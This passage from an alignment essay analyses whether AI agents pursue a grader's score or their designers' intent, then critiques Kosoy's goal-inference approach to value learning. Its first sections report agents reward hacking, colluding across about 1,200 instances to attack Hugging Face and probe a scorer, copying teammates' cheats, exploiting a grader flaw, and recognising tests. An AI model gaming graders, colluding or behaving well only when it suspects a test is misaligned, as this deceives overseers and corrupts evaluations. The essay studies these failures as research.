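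A model's apparent goal can also depend on context. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model studied by Anthropic that cared about reward hacking in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. To explain this, we would again have to choose between an odd goal, with a separate clause for each setting, and an odd belief, that only coding tasks have a grader worth gaming.

### Agents trying to find out how they would be scored

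In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. A Redwood researcher and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describe the incident in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

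By then the agents could get the flags by a method the rules didn't allow. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. According to METR, the attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, and less at stealing answers.

In fact OpenAI's scorer made no such check. An agent could have got full marks by handing in its flag.

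This evidence fits a goal that points to the grader better than it fits the designers' target. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 active on the message board at the time took part. The evidence doesn't distinguish a pointer to the grader from the literal signal, because an agent that wanted exactly what the scorer rewarded, but was wrong about what that was, would have done the same.

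Some agents did things that a pure score-seeker wouldn't obviously do. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt, to gain information for others. They often had little to lose, since other agents recruited those that had almost used up their budget, and at least one recruiter argued that the volunteer's score was already worthless. But having little to lose doesn't explain why they helped. METR found that agents had a general inclination to help their "peers". The goal "get a good score for agents like me" would fit this better than "get a good score for myself", and takes only a few more bits to specify. A habit of cooperating, left over from other training, would fit it too.

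Much of the evidence for the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning, and models sometimes act for reasons they don't write down. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable. Their work did not cover how training had produced this behaviour.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments can vary one influence at a time, which nobody could do in the Hugging Face case. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Many agents could also see a record of their teammates' submissions.

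| What changed | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| A sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 4 of 68 | 30 of 68 |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 4% | 94% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat | 96% | 68% |
| One warning from an honest agent, after a teammate had cheated | 61 of 80 | 12 of 80 |

The first result is what we would expect of a score-seeker. The sentence about acceptance suggested that cheating would work, without changing the rules or showing anyone how to cheat. Vaid prefers a slightly different explanation, that the agents took acceptance as permission. If so, they might have been trying to do what the developers wanted but misjudged what that was. Both explanations predict the same response to an accepted cheat.

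Rejected cheats are more useful for telling mere copying apart from the effects of permission and the hope of a good score, because they give no permission and little hope. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that the record also supplies a method, since language models readily adopt solutions they have just seen, which would make much of the copying a habit. But when single agents saw a working cheat as an anonymous snippet of code, only 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 without the snippet, so knowing the method can't explain the 94 per cent.

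The effect of warnings is evidence against pure score-seeking. A warning from an honest agent sharply reduced cheating, even though it named a rule already in the agents' instructions, along with the faulty test, and didn't lower the score they would get for cheating. Warnings had less effect when the record showed a cheat marked as accepted. In that case, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the same cheat had no label. The agents seem to have given weight to both the rule and the grader, with the balance depending on which they had read about last.

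Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70 per cent, against 32 per cent for agents that had not). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 per cent. Both agents used the same weights, so most of the effect came from the conversation's contents. No single short goal obviously fits all of this behaviour.

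Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. On these problems, the designers' target explains its behavior better than score-seeking or copying does, though score-seeking combined with suspicion of a trap might explain it equally well. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

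Google DeepMind saw something similar among 100 agents working on 71 open problems in mathematics. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the agents had correctly solved 37 of the problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, knowledge of the flaw had spread through their shared library, and the agents had used it to pass the grader on the other 34. Until then, an observer could not have told from the solutions whether the agents were trying to find correct proofs or just to get a pass. Some agents were reluctant to exploit the flaw at first but gave in under competitive pressure, so they probably weren't all seeking only a pass from the start.

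### Inferring a reward from a model's outputs

Inverse reinforcement learning can also be applied to language models directly, by comparing a model before and after training. Developers often train a model to earn reward $r$ while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

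where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

We can measure the first term from the two models. The second is unknown, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If training raises the probability of answer A from 50 to 90 per cent and lowers that of B from 50 to 10, then A's reward exceeds B's by $\beta\ln 9$, or about $2.2\beta$. If $\beta$ is 1, rewards of 2.2 and 0 fit this, and so do 102.2 and 100. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) also concludes that, when updates are exactly Bayesian, the change in behaviour determines only relative rewards.

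The missing constants matter somewhat because a score-seeker would prefer easy questions to hard ones, and comparing answers to the same question can't reveal that preference.

A bigger problem is that the formula produces a reward function that perfectly explains the change between any two models, provided both give every answer some probability. If training taught the model to cheat on faulty tests, the inferred reward for cheating will be high whether the model cheats to get a high score, because it thinks the developers approve, or only out of habit. High accuracy in predicting which answers the model prefers is therefore weak evidence about its goal. Unless someone finds a shorter way to write the inferred reward, its description contains both models, so it scores no better than the contrived function on Kosoy's measure.

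A simplicity penalty would help here by favouring a compact reward that explains nearly as much as a more complex one. It would still need prompts where pleasing the grader and doing what the developers want lead to different answers.

### Models that suspect a test

Those prompts are hard to write because a model may recognise them as tests. Højmark and colleagues give examples from trials where the prompt specified that the grader wanted one thing and users another. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Another thought the grader's stated preference was a trap. GPT-5.5 also treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code that users would want. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so the examples don't show how common this behaviour is. But each model answered as a model that shares the designers' target would, and at least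 the first did so to score well.

This is why the team implanted beliefs by training instead of stating them in the prompt. Even this method may stop working if future models can detect implanted beliefs.

We can work out roughly how much evidence is lost. Suppose a model that shares the designers' target behaves well in 99 per cent of trials. A score-seeker does so in 99 per cent of the trials that it takes for tests and in 50 per cent of the others. If it never suspects a test, each trial in which a model behaves well gives

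$$\log_2\frac{0.99}{0.5}\approx 0.99$$

bits of evidence that the model shares the designers' target. If it suspects a test in nine trials out of ten, it behaves well in 94.1 per cent of them, and each good result gives only

$$\log_2\frac{0.99}{0.941}\approx 0.07$$

bits. We would need about thirteen times as many good results for the same confidence. If it always suspects a test, no number of them is enough.

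Reading the model's reasoning only partly helps. In separate tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints wrote about their grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

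Training against bad behaviour can make the problem worse. If a model that seeks high scores is penalised for lying, it may learn only that graders penalise lies in that kind of situation. Its answers then improve while its goal stays the same, and the situation no longer reveals the difference between that goal and the intended one.

In principle, Kosoy's measure avoids this, because it uses the whole policy, including what the model would do if it had good reason to think nobody was grading it. But if the beliefs we use to judge the model make an absent or mistaken grader very unlikely, the goals of pleasing the grader and doing what the developers want will get nearly the same number of performance bits. Their descriptions are also about equally long, so the choice between them could depend on a difference of a few hundred bits between defining the grader and defining what the developers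 want.

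## Replies and repairs for value learning

If investigators wrongly conclude that a language model's goal is to get high grades, they can usually run another test. A value-learning system that draws the wrong conclusion about what people value will act on it, perhaps with abilities far beyond theirs. So the objection matters more when the system is inferring human values, but establishing it there also requires proving more.

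### What would defeat the approach

To refute simplicity-weighted goal inference as a way of learning values, a critic has to show that the rule ranks a wrong goal first for real people, not only for agents invented as counterexamples. The critic must also show that no principled change to the rule would remove the wrong goal's lead, and that acting on that goal would be bad by those people's own standards.

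The margin between the goals matters because a lead of 200 bits might disappear if we wrote the same goals in another reasonable programming language, but a lead of a million bits wouldn't. A change to the rule is principled if we could defend it without knowing which goal it favours. Penalising computing time is principled, since every real agent has limited time to think. Giving "human flourishing" a one-symbol name in the language is not, because it writes the desired answer into the rule.

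Some wrong goals are fairly harmless. Suppose the rule infers that a woman wants to deserve approval, when she actually wants to be a good friend. A system that acted on the inferred goal might suit her well enough.

### What the three short goals would bring about

Hardly anyone would want a system that maximised their inclusive fitness. It would use the user mainly as a supply of cells, and it would make whatever was easiest to produce that its definition counted as a copy of the user's genome. The DNA in a human cell weighs about six and a half trillionths of a gram, so if loose DNA counted, a tonne of it would hold about 150 million billion copies. If only living descendants counted, the system would raise as many as it could on whatever kept them alive and fertile, but it would have no reason to make them happy.

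A system that maximised pleasure would keep the user's reward signal high for as long as possible. It would probably put the user in something like Nozick's tank and use its remaining resources to guard the tank, perhaps against the user's own children. If the goal specified only the reward channel, the system could also discard every part of the brain not needed for that channel. Some people might accept a milder version, since a minority in the earlier surveys chose the experience machine. For a convinced hedonist, pleasure may not be a wrong goal.

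Approval requires other people, or something that the definition counts as other people. Altering the user's acquaintances until they admired whatever they saw would be easier than making the user admirable. The result might look pleasant from outside, since the user would have 150 friends, all unable to dislike him. If Smith was right that undeserved praise gives little satisfaction, most users would be unhappy to learn why they were admired, and the system would have no reason to tell them.

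People pursue all three goals to some extent without disaster, because they aren't powerful enough to pursue them in these ways. Someone who wants to be liked, for example, usually has to be fairly likeable. A much stronger optimiser has options that its user never had, so goals that lead to similar behaviour in ordinary life can lead to completely different futures. For most people, a critic can therefore easily show that the short goals would be harmful, but will find it much harder to show that the rule would choose one of them.

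### Treating people as agents

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy replies to the claim that people are too irrational to have utility functions. She argues that people who learn they have been behaving irrationally change their behavior, unless the mistake is too minor to be worth the effort. She takes this as a sign that the irrationality isn't part of what they want. It may come from limited time or information, from random noise, or from errors that shrink as conditions for learning improve.

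An older example of Kosoy's shows how goal inference could use such corrections. A patient starts out 90 per cent sure that homeopathy works, then sees a trial that favours conventional medicine. When hurried, he doesn't work out what the trial implies and takes the homeopathic pill, but when he has time to think, he does work it out and takes the conventional one. The goal "take homeopathic pills" explains only the hurried choice, while "take whatever works", together with a mistaken starting belief, explains both. The inferred goal can therefore favour the conventional pill even if hurried choices are far more common.

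This test counts against fitness as the goal. If low fertility were a mistake in the pursuit of descendants, people who learned about it should correct it, but biologists who know the Swedish results don't have dozens of children. Such cases should also carry more weight than refusals of the experience machine, because people quite often learn of better ways to pursue a goal. A simple policy of acting on such information would result in more descendants than the biologists have.

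The results for pleasure and approval are less clear. A man who learns that his bluntness is driving friends away may soften it, or he may say he would rather be honest. People who realise that a long commute is making them miserable often look for another job, but many smokers know what smoking does to them and keep smoking. Kosoy could attribute that to the limits of the human mind, but someone else could attribute it to how much the smokers want to smoke.

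Kosoy also argues that alignment is a normative problem from the start, because anyone who calls an AI system good or safe already assumes that people have more or less definite values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, a concept astronomers can use even though there is no exact fact about which particles belong to the sun. This is a good reply to someone who thinks people have no values. But it doesn't help choose between candidate goals, and a critic who expects the rule to pick pleasure can accept all of it.

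Kosoy also acknowledges a problem with inferring goals from imperfect agents. Presumably we can recover a utility function almost perfectly only as the agency score grows without limit, but an agent in that limit is already optimal, so nobody could help it do better. For an agent with a finite score, errors in the inference might cancel out whatever the system gains by being a better optimiser. Every computable policy has a finite score, so this problem will always arise with people. Kosoy wants to give the system other advantages over its user, such as hardware that can run more computations. That would help it pursue the inferred goal, but wouldn't make the inference more accurate.

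In her first outline of the proposal, Kosoy suspected that an imperfect agent's utility function is somewhat ambiguous, and thought we could probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by some cautious method. An arbitrary choice is safe only if all the remaining candidates would lead a very powerful system to act the same way, but fitness, pleasure and approval would clearly lead it to act in different ways.

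### Thought as action

Kosoy's theory of metacognitive agents could give the measure more evidence about people. Such an agent acts on the outside world and also has something like an internal computer, on which it can run programs and observe their outputs. Its policy therefore includes its choices about what to compute.

Suppose a woman whose father is ill spends a month deciding whether to move back to her home town, then stays where she is. An observer sees no action. If thinking counts as action, her policy also covers what she thought during that month, including the questions she asked herself and the excuses she rejected.

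Reflection like this could lower the scores of the short goals. Another policy could win as much approval as hers without any of those private arguments. If the arguments account for two million of the ten million bits in her policy, the goal of winning approval gets at most eight million performance bits, while a goal that gives weight to deciding honestly could get up to ten million.

But thinking adds performance bits to a goal only if it improves the results by that goal's standard, or if the thinking itself counts toward the goal. A lot of private thought, such as rehearsing an apology, plainly helps a person win approval. Some of it probably has no use, such as lying awake over a clumsy remark from fifteen years ago.

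Counting thoughts as actions can also strengthen the objection, because it may turn the pleasure signal into an input that a very short goal can include. Kosoy has also noted that specifying an agent would then mean specifying how its physical activity corresponds to computations. This adds the same number of bits to every goal we might attribute to the agent, so it can't change their ranking. But different accounts of what the same brain is computing might produce different rankings, and nobody yet knows how to choose between such accounts for a human.

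### Reflective values as a pointer goal

"Whatever this person would endorse on reflection" and "whatever wins this person approval" are both pointer goals. If the two take about as many bits to describe, the length of a full description of the person's reflective values no longer supports the objection.

In the basic version of Kosoy's measure, this pointer is harder to write than it looks, because its program has to either contain the person or find them. If it contains them, it includes their whole policy, so the goal is at least as long as that policy and scores no better than the contrived function that rewards doing exactly what the person does. We could let the goal refer to the person's policy without counting the policy's length, since the measure is already given the policy. But then the contrived function would have almost no length either, and it would always score best.

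The program could instead take the person's verdict from their own history, with a goal such as "end up saying that you endorse how you lived". But a person could achieve this perfectly with a policy of saying so whatever happens, so the goal would get almost no performance bits.

The program must also find the person in the world. By the earlier estimates, picking out the planet, the century and the person takes about 140 bits, plus the bits needed to specify the laws of physics and perhaps a great many chance events. The program then has to recognise the person's thoughts and simulate how they would continue. Kosoy's physicalist version should make this easier. The total could still be a few thousand bits, but it would not obviously be much more than the total for a goal of approval, which also requires finding minds and reading their judgements.

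The pointer also has to specify what counts as reflection. *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* describes how someone might condense a mass of conflicting values into one utility function, but notes that people also have preferences about how to condense them. For example, someone who wants to be a good person but gets a thrill from stealing usually rejects the thrill altogether, rather than settling on stealing only where it does no harm. The essay raises the concern that simulating a person's mind may be the only way to find out where their reflection leads, and that the order in which they consider things could lead them to very different but equally legitimate endpoints. Each order would give a pointer of about the same length, so neither simplicity nor most of the person's behaviour would distinguish between them.

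A full description of a person's values may be shorter than it seems, because many wants follow from more basic ones. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin. De Font-Reaulx has never met the cousin, but the cousin surely doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. We can infer this from more basic wants, such as staying healthy. Suppose a person has 1,000 wants that take 30 bits each to list, and that all of them follow from 50 basic ones plus ordinary knowledge of the world. The description shrinks from 30,000 bits to about 1,500. As de Font-Reaulx points out, a utility function doesn't record that someone wants one thing for the sake of another, but a program that computes the function can still use those connections to save space.

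But a short description doesn't help a goal if the person does badly at it, and many people fall well short of what they would endorse. Suppose a man would, on reflection, care a good deal about strangers, but gives them almost nothing. A policy that kept his skills at work, dropped most of his pastimes and gave away a tenth of his income might do at least as well by his own considered standards. If that policy takes six million bits, his reflective values get at most six million performance bits. In the earlier example, matching the father's fitness by donating sperm took eight million bits. If this man is like the father, and there is no easier way to match his fitness, fitness scores nearly two million bits higher even if the two goals are equally short.

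If someone mostly lives as they think they should, their reflective values could get close to the full ten million and be selected. The rule may therefore work for conscientious people but fail for others.

### Keeping more than one goal

A system could keep all the candidate goals, weight each by its probability, and choose the plan with the best weighted average, rather than commit to the highest-scoring goal. But even a ten-bit lead gives one goal odds of about 1,000 to 1 over another.

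Suppose pleasure is ahead of reflective values, and we rate each plan from 0 to 1 on each goal. Putting the user in an experience machine rates 1 for pleasure and 0 for reflective values, while a good ordinary life rates 0.9 for both. If $w$ is the weight on reflective values, the system chooses the ordinary life only if

$$0.9>1-w,\qquad\text{or}\qquad w>0.1.$$

Pleasure's odds must therefore be less than 9 to 1, a lead of about 3.2 bits. If the ordinary life were nearly as pleasant as the machine and rated 0.999 for pleasure, reflective values could be up to 9.8 bits behind and still change the system's choice. With a lead of thousands of bits, the system would in effect choose as if it had kept only one goal.

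A more cautious system could treat all goals within some margin of the leading one equally, and choose the plan whose lowest rating under any of them is highest. If reflective values were within the margin, it would choose the ordinary life however far ahead pleasure was. But a margin wide enough to include reflective values would also include many other goals. "Reflective values, except that accepting help from a powerful AI system is a disaster" might be only 50 bits longer, and the behaviour of someone who never expects to meet such a system is hardly evidence against it. With that goal in the set, every helpful plan has a terrible lowest rating, so the system does nothing.

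### Telling goals from mistakes

Paul Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* considers a plan in which an AI system observes its user, infers the user's preferences and tries to satisfy them. The plan is attractive partly because people can start building such systems now. To see whether it could work in principle, Christiano makes the inference as easy as possible by supposing that we know what the user would do in every situation and have unlimited computing power.

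He argues that the problem is still hard because we want the system to do better than the person it learns from, so it has to decide which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes. More data won't settle this. A model that predicts people perfectly also predicts their mistakes, and we can't tell from its accuracy which behaviours are mistakes.

Kosoy's rule in effect treats anything in the policy that doesn't help with the highest-scoring goal as a mistake. This isn't obviously right. A widow who visits her husband's grave every week gives up some time and comfort, and may come home sadder than she left. If the highest-scoring goal were pleasure, her visits would count as a mistake, and a system that followed the rule would get her to stop.

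In an early exchange, Christiano asked Kosoy how her approach would work for a committee. The right answer is presumably some fair compromise between the members, and he didn't see how we could find it by asking which preferences the committee satisfies most effectively. Kosoy replied that if the members cooperate so well that no change could benefit one without harming another, the committee acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, and we could infer something close to that sum. Christiano pointed out that almost no real committee cooperates that well. The same may be true of individuals. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers the possibility that a person is really several agents, and suggests that they might cooperate well enough to behave as one. This may be too optimistic, since people sometimes undo their own plans, for example by switching off an alarm they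 set the night before.

Stuart Armstrong proposes adding the missing assumptions explicitly. After he and Mindermann showed that simplicity alone can't separate goals from biases, he proposed a research programme that starts with comparisons people make in their heads, such as imagining two situations and finding one worse. The programme would combine these comparisons into a utility function, relying partly on people's own views about which preferences should take priority. We might also assume that people usually regret a choice because it was a mistake.

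In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman use a person's choices to infer a probability for each possible utility function, allowing for false beliefs and inconsistency. These allowances can reverse the result. Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If we assume people always choose what they want most, we conclude that this person prefers doughnuts. But if we assume people often give in to whatever is close, the plan to go to the café may be better evidence of what they want.

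The effect of an added assumption depends on how we use it. If we treat people's calm statements about their values as evidence that is right nine times out of ten, each independent statement provides about 3.2 bits, so overturning the unintended goal's lead of 1,000 bits takes 316 of them. If we instead require the inferred goal to agree with what people say, one statement is enough. But people sometimes misjudge what they value, and under this requirement no amount of behaviour can correct a mistaken statement.

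Some of these assumptions are principled, such as treating regret as a sign of error, which we could defend before knowing which goal it would favour. We couldn't defend a rule that nobody really wants only pleasure in the same way. Adopting even the principled assumptions means admitting that description length and performance alone aren't enough to infer goals.

June Ku's proposal relies on higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about what to value and how to decide. Ku would identify the decision procedure that a person's brain follows, then ask what utility function the brain would arrive at if it made those higher-order decisions better. Changes from noise, bias or mere association wouldn't count. Because brains are messy, Ku would simulate many ways the person might develop and combine the results, with a safeguard against versions that have become someone else.

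This method deals well with the smoker who wants fewer cravings and the performer who wishes applause mattered less. Genetic fitness would presumably do badly as a candidate goal, since few people have a higher-order wish to spread their genes. A reader objected that what is a bias in one person may be a taste in another. Ku answered that a change is a distortion if it doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. That answer doesn't resolve the case of people who adopted their higher-order standards to impress others. The method also has to identify the brain's decision procedure first, and many procedures would fit the same brain.

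### Asking people instead of watching them

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines value learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot doesn't know at the start. The robot therefore has a reason to learn the function from the human, who has a reason to teach it.

A robot that can ask questions can create its own conflict cases, much as the CoinRun researchers did by moving the coin. This works well for small leads. But at 3.2 bits an answer, overturning a lead of a million bits would take about 315,000 answers, which is nearly two years of questions at one answer a minute for eight hours a day.

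In Kosoy's measure, asking a person a question adds no information about their policy, because the policy already includes what they would answer. But asking can make the conflict cases much more likely to matter. If the person knows that a powerful system will act on their answer, the question is in effect a real offer of an experience machine, so refusing it counts heavily against the hypothesis that their goal is pleasure, as in the earlier calculation.

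Kosoy's protocol would lose much of this benefit because it considers only the user as they were before the system began to influence them, when they may have thought such an offer very unlikely. That restriction guards against manipulation, but a system that learns by asking cannot use it, even though the system chooses the questions and their wording affects people's answers.

A robot that learns a reward by asking people questions still needs a model of human error. People answer carelessly and contradict themselves, and a robot with the wrong model of these mistakes could become certain of the wrong reward after enough questions.

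### Whether values form a utility function

These repairs mostly assume that there is a right utility function to find. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deny that preferences adequately represent human values. They argue that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people, and that some pairs of values may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal.

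Suppose a student can't rank a career in music against one in law. If the two were exactly equal, adding a thousand dollars to the lawyer's salary would make law the better choice, but the student may still be unable to decide. A utility function can't represent this because it has to give each career a number. A rule that always returns a utility function would therefore always get part of the student's preferences wrong, however it weighted the possible goals.

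Defenders of utility functions often appeal to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if they were maximising the expectation of some utility function. One axiom requires that a person can compare any two options, which the student can't do. Kosoy treats such theorems as evidence for expected utility, not proof. She gives more weight to the large body of successful theory that relies on it, and would want a critic to offer a better alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility can't solve.

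As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and negotiated by everyone affected. Such an assistant wouldn't need to know whether its user ultimately wants pleasure. But it would have less guidance in situations that nobody considered during the negotiations, and getting guidance in new situations was one of the main reasons for inferring goals.

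Another difficulty is deciding how much detail a goal should contain. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues with the example of a mouse running towards some cheese. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because the result always depends on how we model the agent and its goals.

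A simplicity penalty leaves out any detail that adds fewer performance bits than it takes to describe, which can exclude details we want. Suppose a shopper wants cheese that nobody has stolen, and the condition takes 30 bits to state. If the shopper has never expected to come across stolen cheese, the condition may add fewer than 30 performance bits, in which case the rule will drop it. Dropping it wouldn't change the shopper's own behaviour, but a system that could easily steal cheese might do so. The rule could omit details like this even if it chose roughly the right goal, and a long list of pleasures or virtues wouldn't prevent this.

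There seems to have been little work in 2025 or 2026 on Kosoy's measure itself. Her undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists her group's main interests as compositional learning theory, metacognitive agents and interactions between several agents. The agency measure isn't on the list, although the work on metacognitive agents might eventually show how to treat thought as action. According to *Math for AI safety*, a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Nobody has such a theory even for AI systems, whose developers can keep a complete record of the training.
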